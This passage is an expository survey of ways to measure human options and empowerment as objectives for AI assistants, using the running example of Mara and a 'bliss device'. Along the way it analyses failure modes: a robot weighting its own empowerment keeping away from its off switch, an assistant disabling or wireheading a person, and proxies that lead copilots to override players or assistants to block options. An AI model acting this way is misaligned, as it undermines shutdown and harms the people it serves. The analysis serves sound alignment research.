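They propose two conditions that any acceptable AI system must meet. First, if *D* contains at least one life beforehand, the system must not leave *D* empty. Second, the system must not take away the lives that are best by the person's own considered values, unless it leaves her others that are at least as good by those values. A life is among the best if no other available life is better for one of her goals and at least as good for the rest.

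Meeting these conditions does not make a system beneficial. London and Heidari call a benefit weak if it only adds a trivial option, as when a smart speaker lets someone play music without picking up her phone. They call it meaningful if it improves a person's access to the central capabilities or helps her carry out her considered plans. Once she can live above every capability threshold, they judge the system mainly by its effect on those plans, so the target for AI extends beyond Nussbaum's minimums.

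The locked device breaks the first condition because it leaves Mara no life that meets all ten minimums. But if one of her eight options meets every minimum and is also best for each of her goals, an AI could take away the other seven and still satisfy both conditions. London and Heidari need not approve of this, because they say that the conditions are necessary, not sufficient. Still, an AI that checked only these conditions would ignore the loss that Sen sees when a person's unchosen ways of life disappear.

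The model has two other gaps that matter for wireheading. It treats a person's considered values as fixed, so it can't be used to evaluate a device that changes them. Its thresholds also depend on a person's characteristics, because someone with a profound disability may be unable to reach the usual level of control over her environment. Read literally, the model would lower Mara's threshold if an AI disabled her, so a designer would have to fix her threshold before the AI acted.

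London and Heidari wrote their model to give ethicists and engineers a common vocabulary. They do not currently intend anyone to automate their criteria, and they expect serious ethical and technical problems if anyone tries.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) object that London and Heidari's approach needs "deep semantic understanding", meaning that an AI would have to know what words such as "humiliation" and "adequate education" refer to in people's lives. They add that the list is difficult to compile. They prefer to measure how many different goals a person could reach, whatever those goals are.

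The first objection is partly a matter of degree. Heitzig and Potham use social norms in their model of how people behave, and they think language models already understand such norms. But understanding a word in conversation is easier than deciding whether millions of people have enough of what it describes. An AI that misread "adequate education" could wrongly conclude that it had met the threshold. Counting goals avoids that mistake but ignores which goals are important. Nussbaum's example of an unimportant capability is being able to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head, and a simple count would give it as much weight as being able to vote.

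## How economists rank sets of options

Economists have shown that ranking sets of options by counting them follows from a few modest assumptions about what it means for one person to have more options than another. Yet Nussbaum's example of whistling "Yankee Doodle Dandy" makes counting look obviously wrong.

Economists call the list of options open to a person an opportunity set, or a menu. Some menus are easy to compare. Suppose Mara can spend the afternoon at the library, at her sister's or in the park, and Ben can only go to the library or the park. Mara has more options, because she has all of Ben's and one more. But if Ben can go swimming or to the cinema instead, neither menu contains the other, and we need a rule to compare them.

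### From three assumptions to a count

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a rule by stating three conditions that a ranking of menus should meet:

- All menus with a single option offer equal freedom, because someone with one option has no choice, whatever the option is.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing one they share, keeps their order.

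They also assumed that if menu A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. They proved that the only ranking that meets all these conditions is the one that ranks menus solely by their number of options.

An example shows why. Mara can go to the library or visit her sister, and Ben can go swimming or to the cinema. The library alone and swimming alone offer equal freedom, since each is a single option. Adding a visit to the sister to both keeps them equal, so {library, sister} offers as much freedom as {swimming, sister}. The sister alone and the cinema alone also offer equal freedom, and adding swimming to both means that {swimming, sister} offers as much freedom as {swimming, cinema}. Mara's menu therefore offers as much freedom as Ben's, although they share no options.

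Suppose Mara can also choose the park. The menu {sister, park} offers more freedom than {sister}, because it has two options rather than one. Adding the library to both menus preserves that order, so {library, sister, park} offers more freedom than {library, sister}, which we already know ranks equal to Ben's menu. The same steps work for menus of any size. Measuring sure choices in bits gives the same ranking, because log₂ *k* rises whenever *k* does.

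Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the conditions one at a time to see which matters most. If two options need only offer at least as much freedom as one, the only other possible ranking treats all menus as equal. If the third condition also covers only adding options, not removing them, we can count options up to some limit, such as five, and ignore any beyond it. The quality of the options makes no difference in any of these cases. Foster concludes that the crucial assumption is that all menus with a single option offer equal freedom.

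### Two buses, and three dreadful options

Suppose someone can get to town by train or on a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus with the same route, timetable and fare. She now has three options instead of two, just as she would if someone had given her a car. An AI scored on the number of options people have could therefore raise its score by adding options that differ only in trivial ways, such as the colour of a bus.

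Sen objected that counting options ignores how good they are. In an example that Foster adapts from him, counting ranks a menu of three options called "great", "terrific" and "wonderful" equal to a menu of three called "bad", "awful" and "dismal". *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) quotes another of his examples, in which he wants to walk home from the office. He thinks it absurd to say that he has as much effective freedom when he may only hop home on one leg as when he may only walk. So he rejects the assumption that all single-option menus offer equal freedom. He also doubts that two options always give more freedom than one, since permission to hop adds nothing for someone who can walk.

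Counting options may be a fair way to measure freedom, despite Sen's objection. Pattanaik and Xu wanted to measure the value of freedom in itself, apart from what it helps people to get, and a person with three bad options does have a choice to make. But counting doesn't work as a measure of welfare, because a person with three good options is plainly better off. Barberà and colleagues also report that Pattanaik and Xu themselves found the counting rule too naive.

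A ranking can combine the number of options with the quality of the best one. Barberà and colleagues describe two such rules. One compares the best options first and uses the number of options only to break ties, so a hundred extra options could never make up for a slightly worse best one. The other compares the number of options first, so two dreadful options beat a single excellent one. Intermediate rules give some weight to both. Foster thinks all such mixtures will seem ad hoc until someone explains why options a person doesn't choose are valuable to her.

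### Counting differences

The natural remedy for duplicates is to count the ways in which options differ. In *A Theory of Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe (2002) developed such a measure for sets of species. They give each attribute a value and add up the values of all the attributes found in the set, counting each attribute once no matter how many species share it.

We can apply the same sum to transport. Suppose that travelling by bus and travelling by train are each worth 5, and that being red and being blue are each worth 0.1. A red bus alone scores 5.1. Adding a blue bus raises the total to only 5.2, whereas adding a train instead raises it to 10.1.

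This deals with the buses, but only because we decided that colour hardly matters. Somebody has to choose the attributes and their values, since the measure does not determine them. *Preference diversity* (Ammann and Puppe, 2025) applies the approach to groups of people with different preferences and offers several measures, which differ in the properties of a preference that count towards diversity. A set of dreadful options can also be diverse, since drowning, burning and falling are very different from one another. We could give the attributes of such options low or negative values, but then we would be judging how good the options are as well as how much they differ.

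One way to avoid such judgements might be to measure how different the options are from one another without using anyone's preferences. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, examined several ways of ranking sets of options on this basis and found that each led to an impossibility result, meaning that no ranking could meet all his conditions.

### What a reasonable person might want

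Barberà and colleagues describe another approach, proposed by Jones and Sugden, which is to judge a menu by the preferences that reasonable people might have in the chooser's position. An option is significant if at least one reasonable person would prefer it to everything else on the menu. Adding an option increases freedom if the option is significant and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

These principles conflict with the assumption that all single options offer equal freedom. Suppose every reasonable person would rather walk home than hop. Adding walking to a menu that has only hopping increases freedom, while adding hopping to a menu that has only walking leaves it unchanged. The menu {walk, hop} therefore offers more freedom than {hop} and the same freedom as {walk}. So {walk} offers more freedom than {hop}, although each is a single option.

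Pattanaik and Xu later studied two rules that use reasonable preferences. The simpler one counts only the options that some reasonable person would rank best on the menu, so hopping doesn't count when walking is available. But the dreadful menu still scores three, because "bad", "awful" and "dismal" could each be somebody's favourite among the three. The other rule compares two menus directly, and also leaves out any option if every reasonable person could find something better on the other menu. Under this rule, the excellent menu scores three and the dreadful one scores zero. Neither rule solves the problem of the two buses, which tie for best and both count if nobody cares about colour.

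Foster proposes a stricter test that deals with both objections. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another if, for every preference the person might have, its best option is at least as good as the other menu's best. A second bus then adds no freedom if nobody cares about colour, and the excellent menu ranks above the dreadful one. But the test cannot rank many pairs of menus, because one is better for some preferences and worse for others.

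The rankings these rules produce depend heavily on which preferences we count as reasonable. If we count only one, Foster's test compares menus by their best option under that preference, and the other options add nothing. If we count every conceivable preference, one menu ranks above another only if it contains all of the other's options and at least one more. Jones and Sugden take the set of reasonable preferences as given, so a designer using their approach would have to decide whose wishes count as reasonable. Barberà and colleagues read Sen as preferring to use the person's own preferences. That avoids the question of who is reasonable, but it brings back Sen's own worry about people who have learned not to want things.

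### Kreps and future tastes

Foster asked why options that a person doesn't choose are valuable to her. One answer is that she may not yet know what she will want. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) considered a person who picks a menu now and an item from it later. Her tastes may change by then, so it can make sense to keep options she would not choose today.

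Let *s* stand for a taste she may have later, *p*(*s*) for its probability, and *u*(*x*, *s*) for how good option *x* would be for her if she had that taste. The value of a menu *M* is

*V*(*M*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × max *u*(*x*, *s*),

where the maximum is over the options *x* on the menu, and the sum is over all the tastes she might have. In words, find the best item for each possible taste, then average these values according to how likely each taste is.

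Suppose Mara has to decide today where to spend Saturday, and she doesn't know whether she will want quiet or company. She could stay in her own town, where she can go to the library or visit her sister, or travel to the city, which has a museum, a gallery and an archive. These made-up figures show how good each would be for her:

| Option | If she wants quiet | If she wants company |
|---|---|---|
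| Library | 8 | 2 |
| Sister | 2 | 8 |
| Museum | 10 | 3 |
| Gallery | 9 | 4 |
| Archive | 7 | 1 |

At home, she will go to the library if she wants quiet and to her sister's if she wants company, and she gets 8 either way. In the city, she will go to the museum (10) if she wants quiet and to the gallery (4) if she wants company. If the two tastes are equally likely, home is worth 8 and the city 7, even though the city has more options. Foster's test cannot rank these menus, because the city is better for one taste and home for the other. Kreps's formula can, but the ranking depends on the probabilities. If *q* is the chance that she will want quiet, the city is worth 10*q* + 4(1 − *q*), which is more than 8 when *q* is above two-thirds.

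If the two tastes are equally likely, each option at home would be worth only 5 on its own. The archive adds nothing to the city because it is never the best choice there, and a second identical museum would add nothing either. Duplicates and dreadful options therefore need no special treatment.

Kreps proved that people behave as if they were using this formula when their rankings of menus meet two conditions. They never rank a menu below a smaller one it contains. And if adding some options to a menu makes no difference to them, adding those options still makes no difference after the menu has grown in other ways. This is a result about how people choose, so treating the formula as a measure of how well off they are requires a further argument. Foster describes how Kenneth Arrow used the same calculation in 1995 to measure freedom. Counting options is a special case of Arrow's measure,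 in which every possible order of preference is equally likely and each option's score is the number of options it matches or beats. So we might count options if we knew nothing about what people want, but we usually know something about their preferences.

### Finding the numbers

An AI using Kreps's formula would need both the probabilities and the values, but it could not work them out just by watching which menus Mara picks. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that in standard versions of the model, such choices do not distinguish a person's tastes from her beliefs about which taste she will have. Suppose Mara thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that she will want company, but every figure in the company column is four times as large. Home is then worth 12.8 and the city 11.2. Every menu's value is 1.6 times what it was, so she would make the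 same choices as before.

Sadowski avoids this problem by letting the person's choice of menu depend on circumstances that others can observe. Ahn and Sarver (2013) instead combine her choice of menu with what she later chooses from it. This also shows whether she anticipated her tastes correctly or overlooked some completely. If Mara has never imagined wanting to paint, an AI that relied on her choice of menus would have no reason to keep a studio open for her.

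Spare options can be valuable even when a person knows what she wants, because her first choice may not be available later. Barberà and colleagues discuss a model of this case by Barberà and Grodal. If Mara were certain that she would want quiet, her sister's house would add nothing to the menu at home by Kreps's formula. But if the library might be closed, her sister's house would be worth having as a second choice.

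Kreps's formula assigns no value to the act of choosing and leaves out the effort of choosing from a long menu. If Mara is sure of her future tastes, and every option is sure to remain available, a menu is worth exactly as much under the formula as its best item. An AI could bring this about by changing her tastes.

### Counting or weighing

A designer who goes back to counting options to avoid judging how people should live will still have to make such judgements, because the count depends on what we treat as a separate option. In the locked bliss device, Mara's eight actions might leave her blissful in eight different rooms. She has eight options, as many as before, if we describe outcomes by where she is, but only one if we describe them by how she feels. To choose between these descriptions, we have to decide whether being in one room rather than another makes enough difference to her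 life.

Weighting the options lets a designer treat eight blissful rooms as worth less than work, a sister and a library. But the designer then has to say what makes those worth more. People will disagree about that, and the formulas work with any answer. If an AI used Kreps's formula with pleasure as the measure of value, the locked device would score at least as high as any menu without it, because its best item gives more pleasure than anything else Mara could do. A plain count gives pleasure no special weight, but it would rank eight kinds of misery equal to eight good ways to spend the day.

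## Empowerment as measured control over the future

A count of options depends on which outcomes we treat as different, and it ignores how reliably a person can bring each one about. Empowerment, a measure from information theory, takes reliability into account and at least partly settles which outcomes count as different. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) as a goal for animals and robots, not as a measure of welfare. They wanted one quantity that could explain why more sugar nearby is good for a bacterium, a higher rank is good for a chimpanzee, and more money in the bank is good for a person. Their answer was that each of these lets its owner do more things. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, also from 2005, they summed up their advice to an agent as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

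### The world as a communication channel

Claude Shannon's theory of communication describes a sender, a receiver and a channel between them that may garble the message. The capacity of the channel is the most information that the received signal can carry about the sent one. Klyubin and colleagues put the same agent at both ends. A person sends a message into the world by acting, and receives it later through her senses. Her empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

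*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is her action, *S* is the later state as she perceives it, and *I*(*A*; *S*) is their mutual information, the number of bits that the state provides about the action. Mutual information depends on how likely each action is to lead to each state and on how often she takes each action. Empowerment is the maximum over all possible frequencies of her actions, so it depends on what her actions would do, but not on which ones she actually takes.

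Without the maximum, the score would drop if Mara fell into the habit of taking only two of her eight actions. (Effective empowerment, which some researchers use to train assistants, goes back to how people actually behave.)

Taking the maximum also stops duplicate actions from distorting the score. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, imagine an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picked each action with equal probability, the mutual information would be about 0.08 bits. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it could take the last action half the time and make the two states equally likely.

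We still have to decide when two results are different. Klyubin and colleagues decide this by what the agent itself perceives. Whether you turn a page with your left hand or your right, the same page shows, but you can feel which hand you used, so for you the results differ. A neurosurgeon might see that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never notice any effect, that ability adds nothing to your empowerment.

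This rule suits a robot with a known set of sensors better than a person, who perceives far more than matters to her. In practice, designers choose which parts of the future to include. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, a 2026 paper, makes this choice explicit with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state an agent seeks to control. Two buses that differ only in colour count as one option if the sensor records only where Mara ends up, and as two if it also records the colour of the bus.

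### Three bits, no bits and half a bit

On an ordinary day, each of Mara's eight actions is sure to lead to a different outcome, so her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani's (2013) review of the early research, *Empowerment*, gives the general rule that if every action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

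In the locked bliss device, all eight actions lead to bliss. However often Mara takes each action, we learn nothing about which one she took from seeing her in bliss, so her empowerment is 0 bits. A dead agent also scores zero, because it can't affect anything, and Salge and colleagues treat a complete loss of empowerment as equivalent to death. By this measure, Mara is no better off in the locked device than if the AI had killed her, which a hedonist will find absurd.

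As with a plain count of options, she gets 3 bits if *S* records which of eight blissful rooms she is in. She gets zero only if the designer leaves the rooms out of *S* or the bliss is so absorbing that she can't tell one room from another.

Most real actions are neither perfectly reliable nor useless. Suppose Mara has two buttons, one for a lamp and one for a radio. Each does its own job 90 per cent of the time and the other's job 10 per cent of the time. The buttons are equally reliable, so the maximum comes from pressing them equally often, which gives 1 bit of uncertainty about which one she pressed. Someone who sees the lamp come on can be only 90 per cent sure that she pressed the lamp button. The uncertainty that remains is

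−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so her empowerment is about 0.53 bits. An error rate of one in ten costs her almost half the control that perfect buttons would give. If the buttons worked only half the time, she would have none. But if each button always did the other's job, she would have the full 1 bit, because she could learn to press the opposite one.

### Computing the capacity

When actions are unreliable in different ways, it is harder to see how often a person should take each one to reach the maximum. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently published a method in 1972 that finds the answer by repeated adjustment:

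1. Give every action the same probability.
2. Work out the overall probability *p*(*s*) of each later state.
3. Score each action by how far its results differ from that overall pattern: *d*(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s* | *a*) log₂ [*p*(*s* | *a*) / *p*(*s*)], where *p*(*s* | *a*) is the chance that action *a* leads to state *s*, and the sum is over all states.
4. Average these scores, weighted by the probabilities of the actions. This is the current estimate of empowerment.
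5. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and go back to step 2. Stop when the estimate barely changes.

Suppose Mara can take either of two roads to the library, or one road to her sister's house, and *S* records only where she arrives. At first each road has probability 1/3, so she reaches the library with probability 2/3. Each library road scores log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58, and the road to her sister's scores log₂ 3, or about 1.58. The average is 0.92 bits. Step 5 multiplies the probabilities of the library roads by 1.5 and that of the other road by 3, then rescales them to 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Both destinations are now equally likely, every road scores 1, and the estimate settles at 1 bit, the same as if only one road led to the library. With unreliable actions, the method usually takes more rounds.

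### How far ahead to look

A single action rarely shows how much someone can do, so researchers usually look at the state after a sequence of several actions. The number of actions is the time horizon. In a simple grid world that Klyubin and colleagues studied, an agent can stay where it is or move to one of four neighbouring squares. It can reach 5 squares in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its empowerment is 2.3, 3.7 and 5.9 bits respectively.

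They then put a box in the grid. A box that the agent can't move gets in its way and slightly lowers its five-step empowerment nearby. A box that it can push raises its empowerment to as much as 7.8 bits, because ending on the same square with the box in a different place counts as a different state. If the agent can't perceive the pushable box, the box doesn't change its empowerment.

The choice of horizon can change whether an action counts as a gain or a loss of empowerment. Mara can do very little on a ten-hour flight, so an AI that looked one hour ahead would count boarding the plane as a loss. An AI that looked two days ahead might count it as a gain, because she would be in a city with many things to do.

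Longer horizons make exact computation impossible. The agent in the grid has 3,125 possible sequences of five actions and almost 10 million sequences of ten. A person who chose among ten actions every minute would have 10⁶⁰ possible sequences in an hour. The Blahut–Arimoto method requires the probability of every later state after each sequence. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) explain in *Efficient Empowerment* that the method is too slow for a robot to use while operating, even when researchers estimate these quantities by random sampling. They and others have developed faster approximations. Some use neural networks, and some consider only a sample of the possible sequences.

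### Human empowerment in place of Asimov's laws

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that robots should act to preserve and increase the empowerment of the people around them. In Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm. It must also obey them and protect itself, in that order of priority. But a robot can't follow these laws unless it knows what "harm" means, and lawyers argue about that in court. Salge and Polani replace each law with a channel capacity:

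| Asimov's law | Replacement | Whose actions affect whose senses |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm to people | Human empowerment | The person's actions, the person's senses |
| Obey people | Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's actions, the robot's sensors |
| Protect yourself | Robot empowerment | The robot's actions, the robot's sensors |

In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's path but cannot hurt the robot. Her empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam so that she can pass. A robot that tries to increase her empowerment will therefore do this, even though nobody has told it that lasers harm people. It has no reason to stand in the beam until she is close enough to walk through. It also avoids standing right beside her, where it would be in her way.

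Robot empowerment made one physical robot usefully cautious. Programmed to follow a person, it did so while avoiding walls and narrow gaps where it might get stuck. In a more worrying simulation, the robot switches off automatically when it comes too close to a person. This reduces its empowerment to zero, so a robot that maximized only its own empowerment would tend to keep away from people.

Transfer empowerment is meant to counteract this. It is higher around the shutdown distance, because the person can stop the robot there by stepping towards it. It is also high wherever the robot can see her and reliably copies her movements, which she could learn to use as commands. But Salge and Polani point out that as the person gains control over the robot's position, the robot loses it. So if designers give any weight to the robot's own empowerment, they give the robot some reason to stay out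 of reach of its off switch.

Salge and Polani also discuss a computer game in which a companion character combined several kinds of empowerment. When enemies threatened both the companion and the player, the companion saved itself first, letting the player take minor damage, and then rescued the player. This breaks Asimov's order of priority, but the player may be better off with a slight injury and a living companion. A robot that strictly followed Asimov's laws would let someone destroy every robot on Earth rather than scratch one person. Salge and Polani suggest that human empowerment alone might settle such cases if the robot looked far enough ahead, since people without robots would be able to do less. This is a conjecture, and they tested their proposal only in simple worlds with short horizons.

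They don't claim that their proposal is a complete ethics for robots. A robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet, but it would not count the benefit of environmental laws, which restrict people now to prevent damage later. The robot also needs a model of what a person can perceive and do. Mistakes in this model lower the score just as real unreliability does, so a robot that did not understand how Mara does her job could undervalue her ability to do it.

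### Protection without a theory of the good life

Despite these difficulties, an AI that aims to empower humans has a reason not to lock Mara in the bliss device, even if its designers never explain friendship or dignity to it. The same reason applies to prison, paralysis and any other condition in which her actions no longer affect what happens, including ones the designers never imagined. Stimulating her pleasure centres does not raise her score unless it also lets her do more. The unlocked device is harder to rule out, because it leaves her all her options.

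The measure is general because it ignores whether outcomes are good. Klyubin and colleagues describe an animal that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash it can see. This ability adds to the animal's empowerment whether or not the flash is useful.

Empowerment also leaves out how a person feels. If Mara had a chronic pain that did not limit what she could do, curing it would not raise her score unless the designers had included her feelings in *S*. Salge and Polani cite some evidence that feelings and empowerment go together, from experiments by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration. This evidence cannot settle the case of the bliss device, which makes Mara feel wonderful but leaves her unable to do anything.

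The formula also leaves out what the person wants. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek out a goal if reaching it leaves the agent with little empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how badly this can go when an AI is supposed to help someone. In its example, a person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to reach it. The AI can either make all four goals reachable or block them and give her a board with seven switches.

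With the board, she can flip one switch or do nothing at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With real help, she can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none of them, which gives 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An AI that maximised her empowerment would give her the switches, even though she could never use them to get what she wanted.

An AI model carried out the paper's derivations, but readers can check this example by hand. The measures can also differ without the useless switches, which might seem artificial. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments that had no such switches and where every outcome was a possible goal. They ranked 50 states in each environment by empowerment, and again by a score based on how likely the person was to reach each goal if she pursued it. The two rankings agreed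 only moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order.

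## Training assistants to raise a person's empowerment

Exact empowerment takes too long to compute in real time, so researchers train assistants on substitutes that are faster to compute. A flaw in the substitute can make an assistant unhelpful in ways that training on exact empowerment would not.

### Measuring how far apart the outcomes are

Many assistants try to infer what a person wants and then help her get it, which can do harm if they guess wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed that assistants increase her control over her surroundings instead. If heavy objects blocked a hallway, the robot should clear them so she could walk where she liked, rather than carry her to the far end.

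The first test of this method used a grid with a simulated person, trapped in the centre by four blocks that only the assistant could move. An assistant that maximised her empowerment, estimated from 1,000 sampled futures, got her to her goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that inferred her goal from two candidates, one of them correct, also always succeeded, and took only 2.6 steps. But it succeeded in only 55 per cent of trials when neither candidate was her real goal, and in 50 per cent when it considered every square a possible goal. In the failed trials, it put a block on the square she wanted to reach. She then waited beside the block, so the assistant learned nothing more about her goal.

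To work with real people, Du and colleagues needed a faster way to estimate empowerment. Their program simulates a few sequences of random actions from the current state and measures the variance of the final positions, or how spread out they are. This estimate can be wrong when the world is unpredictable. If a gale blew Mara's boat to a random part of a lake whatever she did, the final positions would be spread out, but her empowerment would be zero. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes equal randomness everywhere.

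Twenty people tested it on *Lunar Lander*, a difficult computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each played 50 rounds with each of two AI copilots, which could override the player's commands but could not see the flags. Both copilots earned rewards for landing, and one also earned a small bonus for variance. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with the copilot that earned the bonus and 17 per cent with the other.

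The bonus worked mainly by making the spacecraft steadier. Players' comments suggest that they lost some control over the side thrusters as a result. They still rated their control higher with the bonus (4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. When Du and colleagues made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A hovering spacecraft can still go in many directions, unlike a landed one, so a copilot rewarded mostly for variance has little incentive to land.

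### A helper that blocked the way

Du and colleagues' method needs a simulator that can play out possible futures. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn by observation. It assisted a "leader", which was another trained AI agent, not a person. They tried three measures of how much choice the leader had:

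- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader might be in after a given number of steps, if it acts as it usually does.
- Entropic choice is an observer's uncertainty, in bits, about which of those states the leader will be in. Unlikely states add less to it.
- Immediate choice is the uncertainty about the leader's next action alone.

In one test, the leader wanted an apple behind a door that only the helper could open. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to hold the door open. In another test, the door was already open and the apple lay at the end of a dead end, so the helper only had to keep out of the way. Some helpers with a short look-ahead blocked the entrance. They treated going in as a loss of choice because the leader could make few moves inside, even though the apple was there. With a look-ahead of twelve steps, the leader has time to walk back out, so going in no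 longer reduces its choices much.

The same tests exposed a weakness in Du and colleagues' method, which passed both only if the designer set its look-ahead to exactly two steps. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried every look-ahead from one to twelve steps. The assistant opened the door only with two to five steps, and kept out of the way only with one or two.

For larger environments, Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice, which takes much less computation. In a foraging game where two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, a helper rewarded only for the leader's choice did about as well as one rewarded for apples. In a game of tag, helpers rewarded for the leader's choice protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers that received the leader's own reward. The researchers think this was because the leader's choice gave helpers feedback at every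 moment, while the leader's own reward mostly gave them feedback when a pursuer caught the leader.

Immediate choice is high when the leader has several good routes, but also when it doesn't know what to do. Franzmeyer and colleagues fixed the leader's behaviour before training the helper, so the helper couldn't raise immediate choice by making the leader indecisive. An assistant to real people might be able to make them indecisive.

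### Effective empowerment

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, also based their measure on actual behaviour. Let *A*ₜ be the person's action at step *t*, *S*ₜ the state at that step and *S*⁺ a later state. Effective empowerment is the average, over the ways the interaction might go, of

*I*(*A*₀; *S*⁺ | *S*₀) + *γI*(*A*₁; *S*⁺ | *S*₁) + *γ*²*I*(*A*₂; *S*⁺ | *S*₂) + …

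Each term is the number of bits of information that her action gives about a later state, *S*⁺, given the present one. The delay before *S*⁺ is random, and its average length depends on *γ*, a number between 0 and 1. The main experiments set *γ* to 0.9, which makes the average delay about ten steps. The same *γ* also gives less weight to control further in the future.

Unlike Klyubin and colleagues' empowerment, this measure doesn't maximize over the ways she could act, so her unused options don't count. Its advantage is that an assistant can observe how she behaves but has little evidence about actions she never takes. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), which studies how help for one person can harm bystanders, illustrates effective empowerment with two agents locked in separate rooms. The paper gives the agent with a key a higher score, even if that agent chooses not to leave.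 That is correct for ordinary empowerment, but under the formula above, a key that its owner never uses adds nothing.

Myers and colleagues estimate effective empowerment by contrastive learning, which trains a neural network to tell real pairs of things from mismatched ones. The training loop has five steps:

1. The person and the assistant act together, and the system records the states and both sets of actions.
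2. A network learns to match each moment with a state that really followed it, and to reject states that followed other moments. It learns to do this once with the person's action as an input and once without it.
3. The difference between the two matching scores estimates how much more likely her action made the later state.
4. The assistant receives this difference as its reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts its behaviour.
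5. The loop starts again, because the assistant's new behaviour may have changed what her actions can achieve.

Apart from a constant, the difference in step 3 is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. Mara's two buttons control a lamp and a radio, but each turns on the wrong device 10 per cent of the time. If she presses them equally often, the lamp comes on half the time overall, and 90 per cent of the time after she presses the lamp button. When that button works, the reward is log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85. When it turns on the radio instead, the reward is log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.32. The average is 0.53 bits, which is also her empowerment.

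### Results in a simulated kitchen

The new method eventually did about as well as Du and colleagues' method on their grid with two blocks, though it learned more slowly. It did much better on harder versions, with up to ten blocks, where the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

Myers and colleagues then used *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. A program trained by imitation played the "human" cook. The reward-inference assistant tried to work out the cook's aims from its behaviour. The scores below are average rewards in three kitchens.

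| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

Assistants trained on effective empowerment did best in every kitchen, and Du and colleagues' method did worse than random assistance in all three. Both methods aim to empower the cook, so how an assistant estimates empowerment matters a lot. In Cramped Room, even reward inference did worse than random assistance.

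In Coordination Ring, the trained assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues explain that this increased the effect of the cook's actions. A helper trained only to finish dishes might have gone to the fuller pot.

### When empowerment guarantees reward

Myers and colleagues also proved a theorem that links effective empowerment to how well people get what they want. They suppose that a person has some reward function, which gives every state a value for her, and that she usually picks better actions over worse ones. A number *β* measures how strongly she favours the better ones. Let *E* be her effective empowerment and *J* her average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. If the horizon is long enough, then

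√*E* ≤ (*β*/*e*) × *J*,

where *e* is about 2.718. With *β* = 10, an effective empowerment of 0.25 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.14, and an effective empowerment of 1 guarantees at least 0.27.

The proof uses the fact that the direct effect of any one action fades over a long enough horizon. We can then learn about the distant future from the action only because both depend on the person's goal. If her choices made no difference to anything she might want, she would behave the same way whatever her goal was, and we could learn nothing about it from her actions. So if her actions are informative about her goal, they must also affect how much reward she gets.

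The theorem gives a lower bound, so more empowerment raises her guaranteed reward but not necessarily the reward she gets. It also assumes that she can eventually reach every state and that all reward functions are equally likely. *J* therefore averages over everything a person might conceivably want, including things that hardly anyone wants.

An empowerment score based on what a person actually chooses can fall when an assistant gives her the option she most wants. Suppose Mara can go to the library, the park or the pool, and an assistant can also open the way to her sister, the only person or place she wants to visit. While that way is closed, she picks one of the other three at random, and the score is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Once it opens, she goes to her sister 97 per cent of the time and to each of the other places 1 per cent of the time, and the score falls to 0.24 bits. An assistant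 that maximised this score for Mara alone would therefore keep the way to her sister closed.

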